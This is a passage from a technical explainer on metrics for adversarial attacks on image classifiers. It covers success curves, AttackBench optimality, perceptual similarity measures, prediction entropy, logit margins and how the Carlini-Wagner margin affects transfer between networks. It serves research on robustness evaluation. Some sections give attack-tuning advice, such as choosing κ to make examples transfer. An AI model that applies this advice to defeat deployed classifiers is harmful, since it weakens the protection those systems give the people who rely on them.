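For the five images, the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.7.

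### Curves that cross

One attack is better than another if its success curve is higher at every budget, but the curves often cross. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) plots success rate against L2 perturbation size for BIM and for a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next. On CIFAR-10, the momentum variant did better at smaller perturbations and BIM did better at larger ones, and the curves crossed near a 100% success rate. Two researchers who each tested a single budget could therefore correctly report opposite rankings.

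Their remedy is to measure the area under the success curve over a stated range of budgets. The choice of range can still determine which attack scores higher. Suppose attack A needs changes of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 8 to succeed on the five images, and attack B needs 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 4. Between budgets of 0 and 2, the area is 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. Between 0 and 8, it is 5.5 for A and 6.0 for B.

The range should therefore depend on the threat. In Wu and colleagues' example of an intrusion detection system, an attacker needs small changes while security staff are watching but can use larger ones when nobody is. A is the better attack when staff are watching, and B is more reliable when they are not.

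They sample the curve at a limited number of points and recommend fitting a fifth-order polynomial through them, a step that seems unnecessary. A polynomial can dip between two points or rise above 100%, which a true success curve cannot do. Connecting the points with straight lines, which their software also allows, avoids both problems.

### AttackBench's optimality score

AttackBench's optimality score is also based on areas, in this case under curves of robust accuracy. The reference curve belongs to an imaginary attack that combines the smallest changes found for each image. Cinà and colleagues measure the areas from a budget of 0 to ε₀, where the reference curve reaches zero. With A as the clean accuracy,

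optimality = (A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the reference curve)

The product A·ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1. (The published equation has ρ(ε₀) in place of A. This would be zero for the reference attack, and the accompanying text says that the term stands for clean accuracy.)

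In the five-image example, A is 1, ε₀ is 4 and the area under the reference curve is 1.7. Suppose an attack needs twice the minimum change on every image. Its success rate is 100% with no limit on size. The area under its curve up to the cut-off at 4 is (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/5 = 2.6, so its optimality is (4 − 2.6)/(4 − 1.7), or 61%.

The results on CIFAR-10 show how much an unlimited success rate can hide. These figures are averages over five networks, four of them with defences:

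| Norm | Attack | Success rate with no size limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 100% | 98.4% |
| L0 | PDPGD | 99.5% | 39.3% |
| L2 | DDN | 100% | 92.9% |
| L2 | DeepFool | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.6% |
| L∞ | FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |

All six attacks almost always succeed eventually, but three of them need much larger changes than necessary. The DeepFool result casts doubt on Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' belief that their method comes close to the true minimum. DeepFool stops once the label changes, and in these tests it used only about a quarter of the 2,000 passes through the network that each attack was allowed. Stronger attacks can use the remaining passes to look for a smaller change. The score is for one library's version of DeepFool, and faulty or poorly configured code can also lower an attack's optimality.

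Fixed-budget attacks did well once Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest budget that worked. In the L2 norm, ordinary Auto-PGD matched DDN's score of 92.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found.

The optimality score gives the least weight to images that are hard to attack, because the most an image can add to the score is proportional to ε₀ − d*. In the five-image example, an attack that fails completely on the hardest image but matches the reference on the other four has an optimality of 100%, because the comparison stops at the budget where the hardest image would first have counted. On ImageNet in L0, the VFGA attack had a higher optimality than PDPGD (71.2% versus 53.6%), although VFGA succeeded on only 63.6% of images and PDPGD succeeded on all of them.

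One unusual image can also raise every attack's score. If the hardest of the five images had a minimum of 20 instead of 4, the attack that always needs twice the minimum would score 94% instead of 61%. Cinà and colleagues intended the score to penalise attacks less on more robust models, but in this example four of the five images are no harder to attack than before.

### Dividing success by size

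The *Evaluation* page in the documentation for AdvSecureNet, a software library, gives a simpler way to combine the two measurements. It defines "perturbation effectiveness" as the attack success rate divided by the perturbation size. The metric's stated purpose is to distinguish attacks that succeed often with large changes from attacks that succeed less often with small ones.

The ratio of success rate to perturbation size doesn't show whether an attack succeeds often or uses small perturbations. An attack with a success rate of 90% at size 3 and one with a success rate of 30% at size 1 both score 0.3.

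It also gives the same attack on the same model different scores at different budgets. In the five-image example, a perfect attack scores 0.4 at a budget of 0.5, 0.6 at 1, 0.4 at 2, and 0.25 at 4. The highest score depends on where the success curve is steep relative to the budget, not on how large a change the attacker can make. An attack that breaks 10% of images at a size of 0.01 scores 10, while one that breaks 90% at 0.1 scores 9, even though the second would be far more useful to most attackers.

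Dividing the success rate by the perturbation size also assumes that halving the perturbation is worth as much as doubling the success rate. Nothing in the definition justifies this assumption. Reporting the success rate at several perturbation budgets takes little more space and loses much less information.

### Small norms and visible changes

Researchers limit the norm partly because they want changes that people won't notice, but a norm is a poor guide to what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but can produce a large norm, while removing a few important edges can alter what a person sees while keeping the norm small. An extreme case of a shift uses an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every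 pixel by 1, the largest change possible, but a viewer would see the same stripes.

Altering a single pixel gives the smallest possible L0, but Zhang and colleagues call the one-pixel attack arguably one of the most visible. They also built a filter that exposes many perturbations too faint to see. It subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides by the local variation, without needing the original image. Their own attack makes the perturbation smooth in flat areas of the image and rough only where the image already has texture. In one example, this perturbation is larger in L2 than the Carlini-Wagner one, but they judged it invisible even after magnification. They didn't test visibility with other viewers.

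Measures from image processing are an obvious alternative. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels, adds nothing to a comparison of images of equal size. It depends only on the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by n, so it ranks perturbations exactly as L2 does. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does add something:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2σ_{xx′} + C₂) / ( (μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂) )

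Here μ and μ′ are the average pixel values of the original and altered images, σ² and σ′² are their variances, σ_{xx′} is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

Perturbations with the same L∞ and L2 norms can have very different SSIM scores. On a 28-by-28 image, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ of 0.1 and an L2 of 2.8, whether the pixels get brighter or darker. For a low-contrast image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of about 0.98, while moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random gives about 0.67. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the same random noise gives about 0.95, which fits the observation that texture hides noise.

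SSIM still doesn't reproduce human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on when people just notice a difference between images. Pixel norms, 1 − SSIM and distances between a neural network's internal representations all failed to match people's judgements. The L3 norm, which sums the cubes of the changes, came closest but still left a lot of variation. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also reject the usual norms as measures of perceived similarity. They used people's ratings of adversarial images to test fifteen image-fidelity measures as replacements.

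*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a more favourable result when it tested LPIPS, a learned measure that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. In a study with human viewers, covering seven types of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS distance correlated well with how visible the changes were. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 experiment, because a measure could rank attacks correctly by their average visibility and still fail to predict when someone will notice a change in a particular image.

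Learned measures such as LPIPS can themselves be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations can change which of two images scores as closer to a reference under such a measure, while people's opinion stays the same. An attacker who must keep the LPIPS distance small could therefore exploit errors in LPIPS as well as errors in the classifier.

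Puccetti and colleagues tested whether a wider set of measurements could predict an attack's success and detection rates. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images, against two networks, and measured each altered image with four norms and eight image-quality measures. If attacks with similar measurements also had similar success and detection rates, testers could run just one attack from each group. The researchers found a few such groups, mostly among attacks that work in similar ways, such as FGSM and BIM. But many attacks fitted no group, and some groupings held for only one network. They advise against leaving attacks out of a test on the basis of such measurements.

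They also report that a model trained on the measurements predicted attack success well. This is limited evidence because ten of the 12 attacks had success rates of 88% or more, so predicting success every time would have been right for most images. The study used no human viewers, so it provides no evidence about how visible the perturbations were.

Some attacks set no limit on the norm of the perturbation. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes two, one that recolours an image and one that changes its texture. Online workers saw each altered image next to its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. At least ten workers judged each of 600 pairs per attack, so the gap between the texture result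 and 50% is probably real, though small.

### Budgets that change the true label

An adversarial example can contain visible changes. A stop sign with a sticker on it, for instance, is still a stop sign. But if the perturbation budget is too large, the attacker can change what the image shows.

The largest acceptable perturbation depends on the norm. Suppose an attacker turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 by painting a white bar, eight pixels long and two pixels thick, on a black background. This change has an L2 norm of √16 = 4. Changing every pixel by 0.15 has an L2 norm of 4.2 and would leave the 1 easy to read. An L2 limit that allows this harmless change therefore also allows the attacker to paint a genuine 7. An L∞ limit of 0.15 would rule out the white bar, although it would allow a faint grey one.

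The distance between images of different classes limits how large the perturbation budget ε can usefully be. If two images with different true labels are at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A model must give that midpoint a single label, which will differ from the true label of at least one of the two originals. No model can therefore reduce the success rate to zero at that budget. These unavoidable successes come from the evaluation's assumption that every image within the budget keeps its original label.

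At an L∞ budget of 0.5, this applies to every pair of images, since all of them can become the same grey square.

### Large changes that keep the label

A larger budget can't lower the best possible success rate, but a larger change can easily fail where a smaller one succeeds, because its direction matters as well as its size. Among the images that Puccetti and colleagues list, one made with HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, fooled the network with an L2 of 0.21. Another, made with a universal perturbation (a single pattern meant to work on many images), failed with an L2 of 1.44.

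Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual attack, which raises the loss with a small change. They moved the image far from the original while lowering the loss, so that the model would keep its label. They began with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all labelled correctly. After 250 steps at a stated perturbation size of 80 on the 0–255 pixel scale, Inception v3 kept its original label on 65% to 92% of the images, depending on the method. Its average confidence was between 86% and 94%. The SSIM between the original and altered images was below 0.01, and Nie and colleagues describe images made with these settings as too blurred to show anything useful.

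Some researchers count an attack as successful when the model's predicted label stays the same, which is the opposite of the usual definition. A standard untargeted evaluation would record the same images as failed attacks with very large perturbations.

The exact size of the perturbations is uncertain. If no pixel value changes by more than 80 out of 255, the PSNR can't fall below 10.1 decibels, but the paper reports values between 6.0 and 7.3. Either the changes were larger than 80 or the PSNR calculation used a different pixel scale. Either way, the changes far exceeded the budgets that researchers normally use.

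The other three networks each kept the label on fewer than 1% of the images made for Inception v3. This doesn't make them less accurate than Inception v3, because "dog" is no longer a correct label for a photograph once nobody can recognise the dog in it.

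## What prediction entropy measures

Success rate and perturbation size leave out how the model divides its probability among the classes when it receives the altered image. Prediction entropy summarises that division in one number. For a model that gives class i the probability p_i, it is

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

A class with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. The logarithm has base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. Some papers use the natural logarithm and report nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

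Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of classes, when every class is equally probable. The maximum is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 9.97 bits for 1,000. Wei and colleagues give the example of a ten-class prediction with probability 0.8 for one class and 0.2 for another. Its entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

Prediction entropy does not depend on which class is correct. As *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out, a prediction with a probability of 1 has zero entropy whether it is right or wrong.

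### Confidence, probability gap and logit margin

Three simpler measures use only the most probable classes. Let p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ be the largest and second-largest probabilities. Confidence is p₍₁₎, the probability gap is p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎, and the logit margin equals ln(p₍₁₎/p₍₂₎).

*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) notes that with only two classes, entropy, confidence and the gap rank inputs in the same order, and the logit margin does too. With more classes, the rankings can differ. The table shows five possible predictions of a ten-class model, with negligible probabilities written as 0.

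| Probabilities | Confidence | Gap | Logit margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, eight at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, nine at 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 2.58 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, seven at 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| 0.4, 0.3, eight at 0.0375 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 2.47 |
| 0.865, nine at 0.015 | 0.865 | 0.85 | 4.1 | 1.00 |

The two predictions with a confidence of 0.5 look equally uncertain if we compare only their confidence, even though one is a tie between two classes and the other clearly favors a single class. Entropy does worse than confidence here because it is lower for the tie, which makes the tie look more certain. The two predictions with a confidence of 0.4 differ only in entropy, because only entropy depends on how the model spreads the remaining 0.3 of the probability.

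Whether that extra information helps depends on the purpose. *Active Learning with Point Supervision for Cost-Effective Panicle Detection in Cereal Crops* (2019) uses similar cases to argue for entropy when choosing which images people should label next. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) instead uses a gap-based measure because it peaks at every boundary between two classes, whereas entropy peaks only where all classes tie. One of its datasets has 26 labels, so a two-way tie has 1 bit of entropy out of a maximum of 4.7. Someone who wants to know whether an adversarial example barely crossed the decision boundary needs the gap or the logit margin.

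The gap and the logit margin are both zero at a tie, but the gap can't exceed 1. With two classes, logit margins of 5 and 10 correspond to gaps of 0.987 and 0.9999, so the gap barely separates them.

A small gap between the top two classes means that the model's output is close to a tie, but it doesn't give the input's distance to the decision boundary in pixels. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (2020) treats a small gap as a sign that an input lies near the boundary between those classes. This is a reasonable guide within one model but can fail across models. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a label can't change unless the logits move a straight-line distance of at least the logit margin divided by √2. If a perturbation of L2 size d moves a network's logits by at most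 10d, a logit margin of 5 guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.35 changes the label. If the limit is 100d, the same margin guarantees this only for perturbations smaller than 0.035.

On unaltered images, the choice of measure may matter little in practice. Kalita and Singh tested how well each measure separated correct predictions from mistakes on 16 combinations of network and dataset. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores as more certain than a randomly chosen mistake, was 0.876 for confidence, 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.870 for entropy.

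### DEEPSEC's confidence metrics

DEEPSEC, the platform that Carlini criticised, includes three averages of this kind. It takes all of them over successful adversarial examples only:

- Average confidence of adversarial class is the mean probability of the wrong class that the model predicts.
- Average confidence of true class is the mean probability that the model still gives to the correct class.
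- Noise tolerance estimation is the mean gap between the predicted wrong class and the next most probable class.

In the earlier cat photograph example, the first network's mistake contributes 0.518, 0.424 and 0.094 to the three averages. The mistake by the network that was 99% confident in "dog" contributes 0.991, 0.007 and 0.984.

DEEPSEC's "noise tolerance" metric is just the gap, computed without adding any noise, so its name overstates what it measures. DEEPSEC argues that an example with a large gap should keep its wrong label when noise is added, but the gap doesn't measure how quickly noise would change the logits. To test this directly, a researcher can add noise to adversarial examples and count how many still fool the model.

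Confidence in the true class shows whether the correct answer is still close to being predicted. Even when that confidence is near zero, the predicted class could be almost tied with another wrong class. This doesn't matter for an untargeted attack, since both labels are wrong, but a targeted attack would have only just succeeded.

### The range of entropy at a given confidence

Let c be the confidence and m the number of classes. The entropy splits into two parts:

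H = h(c) + (1 − c) · H_rest, where h(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

Here h(c) is the uncertainty, under the model's probabilities, about whether the predicted class is correct. H_rest is the entropy of the other classes after their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls H_rest non-maximal entropy and uses it as a metric on its own.

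Entropy is highest when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly. H_rest then equals log₂(m − 1), so

H_max = h(c) + (1 − c) log₂(m − 1)

This has the same form as Fano's inequality, which *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) states with the error probability in place of 1 − c. The proof in *Quantum information theory* also treats correct and incorrect guesses separately. But under attack, 1 − c is only the model's estimate of its error probability. The actual error rate among successful adversarial examples is 100%, whatever the model's confidence.

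Entropy is lowest when as few classes as possible share the remaining probability. Suppose two classes other than the predicted one have probabilities a and b, with a at least as large as b. Moving probability from b to a makes the distribution less even and lowers the entropy. This can continue until b reaches zero or a reaches c, since no class can be more probable than the predicted one. At the end, k classes have probability c, where k is the largest whole number with kc ≤ 1, and one class has whatever is left:

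H_min = −kc log₂ c − (1 − kc) log₂(1 − kc)

If c is above 0.5, then k is 1 and the lowest possible entropy is simply h(c).

For ten classes and a confidence of 86.5%, entropy can range from 0.57 to 1.00 bits. It reaches 1.00, to two decimals, when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, and the winning class is then 58 times as probable as any other. A 50/50 tie between two classes has exactly 1 bit of entropy too, but its logit margin is zero. An entropy of 1 bit can therefore come from either a marginal success or a fairly confident one, which makes it hard to identify marginal successes from entropy.

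More classes make the problem worse. With 1,000 classes, a prediction can have 1 bit of entropy at a confidence of 93.5%. Dividing the entropy by its maximum puts every model on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't help, because a two-way tie then scores 0.30 with ten classes and 0.10 with 1,000.

The same reasoning gives the range of logit margins for any entropy. The margin is smallest when the runner-up has all the remaining probability, or when the top two classes tie if the entropy is at least 1 bit. It is largest when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly. For ten classes, the ranges are:

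| Entropy (bits) | Smallest possible logit margin | Largest possible logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.6 |

Low entropy rules out a near-tie between the top two classes. When two classes tie for first place, neither can have a probability above 0.5, and a confidence of 0.5 or less means an entropy of at least 1 bit, with any number of classes. *Closing the Gap* (2023) uses the 0.5 limit to describe the low-confidence images that decision-based attacks send to a model near its boundary. A successful adversarial example with an entropy of 0.1 bits can't be marginal, because its logit margin is at least 4.3. An entropy of 1 or 2 bits doesn't show whether an example is marginal. Only an entropy near the maximum forces the margin towards zero, because all the classes are then close to tied.

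These ranges hold whatever the scale of the logits, but rescaling them changes both entropy and margin without changing any label.

### From the source class to the target class

Suppose an attack gradually moves an image from its original class to a wrong one, and all other classes remain negligible. The entropy is 0.06 bits when the original class leads by a logit margin of 5, 0.53 bits when it leads by 2, and 1 bit at the decision boundary. It then falls symmetrically, to 0.53 bits when the wrong class leads by 2 and 0.06 bits when it leads by 5. A failed attack that barely affected the model can therefore have the same entropy as a confident success.

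Entropy can peak away from the boundary if other classes gain probability during the attack. At the boundary, the probabilities might be 0.45 for the original class, 0.45 for the target and 0.10 for a third class, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. If they then change to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the entropy rises to 1.5 bits, even though the target now has twice the probability of either other class.

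Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2020), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, observed a rise and fall of this kind when they ran BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, on one image at increasing budgets. Entropy was almost at its maximum at the budget where the model began to give the wrong label, then fell as the model became more confident in its mistake. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would tend to leave the image near that peak, while one that uses all its steps can push the image well past it.

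They ran the network 50 times on each image with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time, and computed the entropy of the average prediction. This differs slightly from the entropy defined here. If half of the runs gave one label with certainty and the other half gave another, the entropy of the average prediction would be 1 bit, even though each run's entropy would be zero.

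Tuna and colleagues also tested whether entropy could separate attacked images from clean and randomly noisy ones across whole datasets. On handwritten digits under BIM, the AUROC fell from 0.94 at a budget of 0.12 to 0.64 at 0.30, as one would expect if the larger budget took many images past the peak. Under single-step FGSM it hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.88. On CIFAR-10 under BIM it rose from 0.84 at 0.02 to 0.95 at 0.04. The detector, which was trained on attacked images, may have learned to treat unusually low entropy as a sign of attack. The CIFAR-10 network was only 81% accurate, so many clean images may have had considerable entropy.

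Results from Kalita and Singh make this explanation plausible. They ran ten steps of PGD against 14 CIFAR-10 networks and compared the networks' confidence on clean and attacked images. Confidence was higher on the attacked image in about 63% of random pairs of one clean and one attacked image at a budget of 2/255, 90% at 4/255 and 98% at 8/255.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) argues that attacks generally lower entropy as a side effect, because probabilities must add up to 1. This is correct for a targeted attack that keeps raising its target's probability, since entropy approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. But an untargeted attack that only lowers the original class's probability need not lower entropy. In a ten-class model, that probability could fall to zero while the other nine classes shared the rest equally, giving an entropy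 of 3.17 bits. Wei and colleagues measured rising entropy under untargeted FGSM on handwritten digits.

An attack can also cross the boundary without any recorded rise in entropy. Wei and colleagues followed a ten-step targeted JSMA attack that made a model classify a handwritten 1 as an 8. For the first eight steps, the model gave the label 1 a probability of 1, to the precision reported. At the ninth step, it gave the label 4 a probability of 1, and at the tenth it gave the label 8 a probability of 0.9933. The entropy stayed close to zero until the last step, when it was only 0.06 bits. Each step set a pixel to its maximum value, so the image jumped over the narrow regions where two classes were nearly tied.

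### How to report entropy

Entropy can't show whether an attack succeeded, so a researcher has to check the labels before interpreting it. Wei and colleagues average entropy over all N attacked images and suggest that this average can help distinguish attacks with high success rates from those with low ones. But they observe that clean images and failed attacks both have low entropy, and the average includes failed attacks along with successful ones.

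Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 images. Attack A's successes have an entropy of 0.05 bits and its failures 1.2 bits, while attack B's values are reversed. Both attacks average 0.625 bits overall, but the average over successes alone shows that A produces confident mistakes. The entropy of the failures is worth reporting separately because it may reveal images that an attack almost pushed across the decision boundary.

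It is possible to build the true label into the metric instead. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* does this for a different problem, inferring whether an input was in a model's training data. With y as the true label, its modified entropy is

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i log(1 − p_i)

The modified entropy falls as the probability of the correct class rises, and increases with the probability of any wrong class. In base 2, the cat photograph scores 0.01 before the attack, 1.26 after the marginal success and about 14 after the confident one. The measure therefore distinguishes confident correct predictions from confident wrong ones, which ordinary entropy does not. But it has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate an average. It also doesn't show whether the label changed.

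Averaging entropy over only the successful examples creates the same selection problem as averaging perturbation size over them, and DEEPSEC's three metrics share this problem. A weak attack may succeed only on images that were already near the decision boundary. Reporting the number of successes makes this visible. To compare two attacks directly, a researcher can also compute entropy over the images on which both succeed.

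The mean entropy of an attack's successes can differ from the entropy of every one of them. Suppose that on half of the successes the model is split evenly between two labels, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, and that on the other half it is certain of the wrong label, which gives an entropy of 0. The mean entropy is then 0.5 bits. A single ten-class prediction with that entropy would have a logit margin of at least 2.1, yet half of these successes have a margin of zero. The mean confidence is 75%, but a single prediction with that confidence would have an entropy of at least 0.81 bits. A histogram or a few percentiles would show the two groups.

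The logit margin should be reported with the entropy because it directly measures how far the predicted class scores above the runner-up. It is best to calculate it from the logits, since rounding can turn a small probability into zero. In the ten-step attack on the handwritten 1, the entropy stayed near zero for the first eight steps, but the logits changed a great deal. Class 1's lead over class 4 shrank from 1,485 to 141 before the label changed.

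## Confident and marginal attacks

A successful attack can make the model assign nearly equal probability to two labels or almost all of it to the wrong one. A success is marginal if its logit margin is near zero and confident if the margin is large, though no standard threshold separates them. The attack's objective and stopping rule largely determine which kind it produces.

### Stopping rules

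DeepFool stops once the label changes, so its successes should be marginal, and its final 2% extension of the perturbation adds very little confidence. Suppose the correct class leads a wrong one by 10 in the logits, and this lead shrinks at a constant rate on the way to the decision boundary. Going 2% further gives the wrong class a lead of 0.2. If all other classes have negligible probability, the model is then 55% confident in the wrong label, with an entropy of 0.99 bits.

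The constant rate is a simplification, but Carlini and Wagner found some support for it. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. They measured this on the first 1,000 test images of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10.

PGD's usual loss, −log p_y, keeps growing past the decision boundary as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so the attack uses all its steps and often ends with a confident success. But a researcher can stop PGD at the first wrong label, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did, or keep only the smallest perturbation that worked. Both choices favour marginal successes, so we can't tell from the attack's name alone which kind to expect. FGSM takes one step of fixed length, and how confident its successes are depends on where that step lands.

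Measured confidences don't always match these expectations. Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, attacked the ImageNet classifier VGG19 and averaged its confidence in the wrong label over successful attacks. The average was 58.8% under FGSM and 44.6% under DeepFool, which is the expected order. But it was 58.3% under the boundary attack, which starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it as close as possible to the original, so it should end near the decision boundary.

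The true class had a mean probability of only 4.1% after DeepFool and 2.3% after the boundary attack. When an image has just crossed the boundary from its true class, VGG19 should give the true class and the new one nearly equal probabilities. If the averages include images that VGG19 mislabelled before the attack, that would explain part of the discrepancy. DeepFool also succeeded on 60.6% of images, far less often than in AttackBench's tests, so the implementation or its settings may have been unusual, and these averages are weak evidence about how DeepFool normally behaves.

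### From κ to entropy

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ is the minimum margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit, so a successful attack makes the target class at least e^κ times as probable as any other. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results, so the small perturbations they reported came from attacks that required no margin.

A minimum margin puts a ceiling on entropy. With m classes, entropy is highest when all the other classes tie at exactly κ below the target. The target's probability is then

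c = 1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−κ))

and the earlier formula for the highest entropy at a given confidence, h(c) + (1 − c) log₂(m − 1), gives the ceiling.

| κ | Target's minimum lead in probability | Highest entropy, 10 classes (bits) | Highest entropy, 1,000 classes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 3.32 | 9.97 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 2.73 | 9.95 |
| 5 | 148 times | 0.50 | 9.23 |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 0.006 | 0.69 |
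| 20 | 485 million times | below 0.000001 | 0.00006 |

With ten classes, a margin of 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 94% and an entropy below about 0.50 bits. With 1,000 classes, the same margin guarantees a confidence of only 13%, because the other 999 classes could each have 1/148 of the target's probability. The entropy would then be close to its maximum. Real predictions rarely spread probability so evenly, but an attacker who wants to guarantee low entropy on ImageNet needs a κ of 10 or more.

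The table also shows that, for ten classes, entropy separates a margin of 0 from a margin of 5 reasonably well when the probability outside the top two classes is small. It can't separate a margin of 10 from a margin of 20, because both give an entropy of practically zero.

### Do confident successes transfer better?

Carlini and Wagner expected examples with a larger margin on one model to fool a second model more often. Two networks trained on similar data tend to have similar but not identical decision boundaries. An image just past the first network's boundary may still be on the correct side of the second's, and pushing it further makes it more likely to cross both.

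They tested this by training two digit classifiers, each on half of the training data, and attacking one of them with values of κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the other classifier rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the other classifier used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

Measuring only entropy on the attacked model would have missed much of this effect. Entropy is already below 0.006 bits at κ = 10, where transfer was only about halfway through its rise. It would therefore be almost the same for examples at κ = 10, 20 and 40, although their success against the second network differed widely.

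*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, takes the rise in transfer as evidence that κ controls how robust an adversarial example is. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) later tested transfer with more attacks and larger networks. They trained networks of the same design from different random starting points, attacked one and tried the resulting images on another. They used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, and defined the transfer rate as the share of examples that fooled the first network and also fooled the second, out of all those that fooled the first. The results below are for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either SGD or Adam, two common optimisation algorithms.

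| Attack | Transfer, SGD | Mean L2 size, SGD | Transfer, Adam | Mean L2 size, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.85% | 0.178 | 3.13% | 0.141 |
| DeepFool | 5.52% | 0.413 | 3.65% | 0.283 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.91% | 0.991 | 25.08% | 0.265 |
| PGD, 40 steps, ε = 8/255 | 89.89% | 1.409 | 98.19% | 1.430 |

The two attacks that aim for the boundary rarely transferred. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute this to low-confidence examples with perturbations tailored to one network. Raising κ from 0 to 30 increased transfer between the SGD networks from 4% to 83%, but it also made the perturbation 5.6 times as large, and a larger perturbation might transfer better whatever the example's margin.

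On the Adam networks, the κ = 30 perturbations were slightly smaller in L2 than DeepFool's but transferred almost seven times as often, so L2 size alone can't explain the difference. The comparison is still confounded, because the largest change to any single colour value was more than five times as big for κ = 30 (0.033 versus 0.006).

κ = 30 worked much less well on the Adam networks, probably because the same logit margin doesn't put an image equally far past the decision boundary on every model. If the margin changes at a constant rate along the attack's path, the perturbation grows by a factor of 1 + κ/m₀, where m₀ is the correct class's logit lead on the original image. The growth in L2 size then implies a typical m₀ of about 7 for the SGD networks and 34 for the Adam networks. These are rough estimates from averages, but they suggest that an Adam network's logits vary over a much wider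 range, so a lead of 30 puts an image only slightly past the boundary.

The tests between the two types of network fit this explanation. Examples made at κ = 30 on an SGD network fooled an Adam network 88% of the time, but examples made on an Adam network fooled an SGD network only 15% of the time. The difference comes from the network on which the attacker made the example, since the first rate would be low if Adam networks were simply harder to fool with transferred examples.

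An attacker who wants transfer should therefore choose κ relative to the model's usual logit margins. Even on SGD networks, κ = 30 did not guarantee transfer. For a VGG11 network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, the transfer rate rose from 4% at κ = 0 to only 47% at κ = 30.

### Confidence of adversarially trained models

The model also affects how confident the wrong prediction is when an attack succeeds. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked two ordinary digit classifiers, whose mistakes were confident on average. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, appears to make such mistakes less common. Grabinski and colleagues (2022) reported in *Robust Models Are Less Over-Confident* that adversarially trained models are less confident than ordinary ones when an attack fools them.

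*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mechanism. It measured the boundary around 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images by searching for the closest boundary point, then for further close points in directions perpendicular to those already found. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did.

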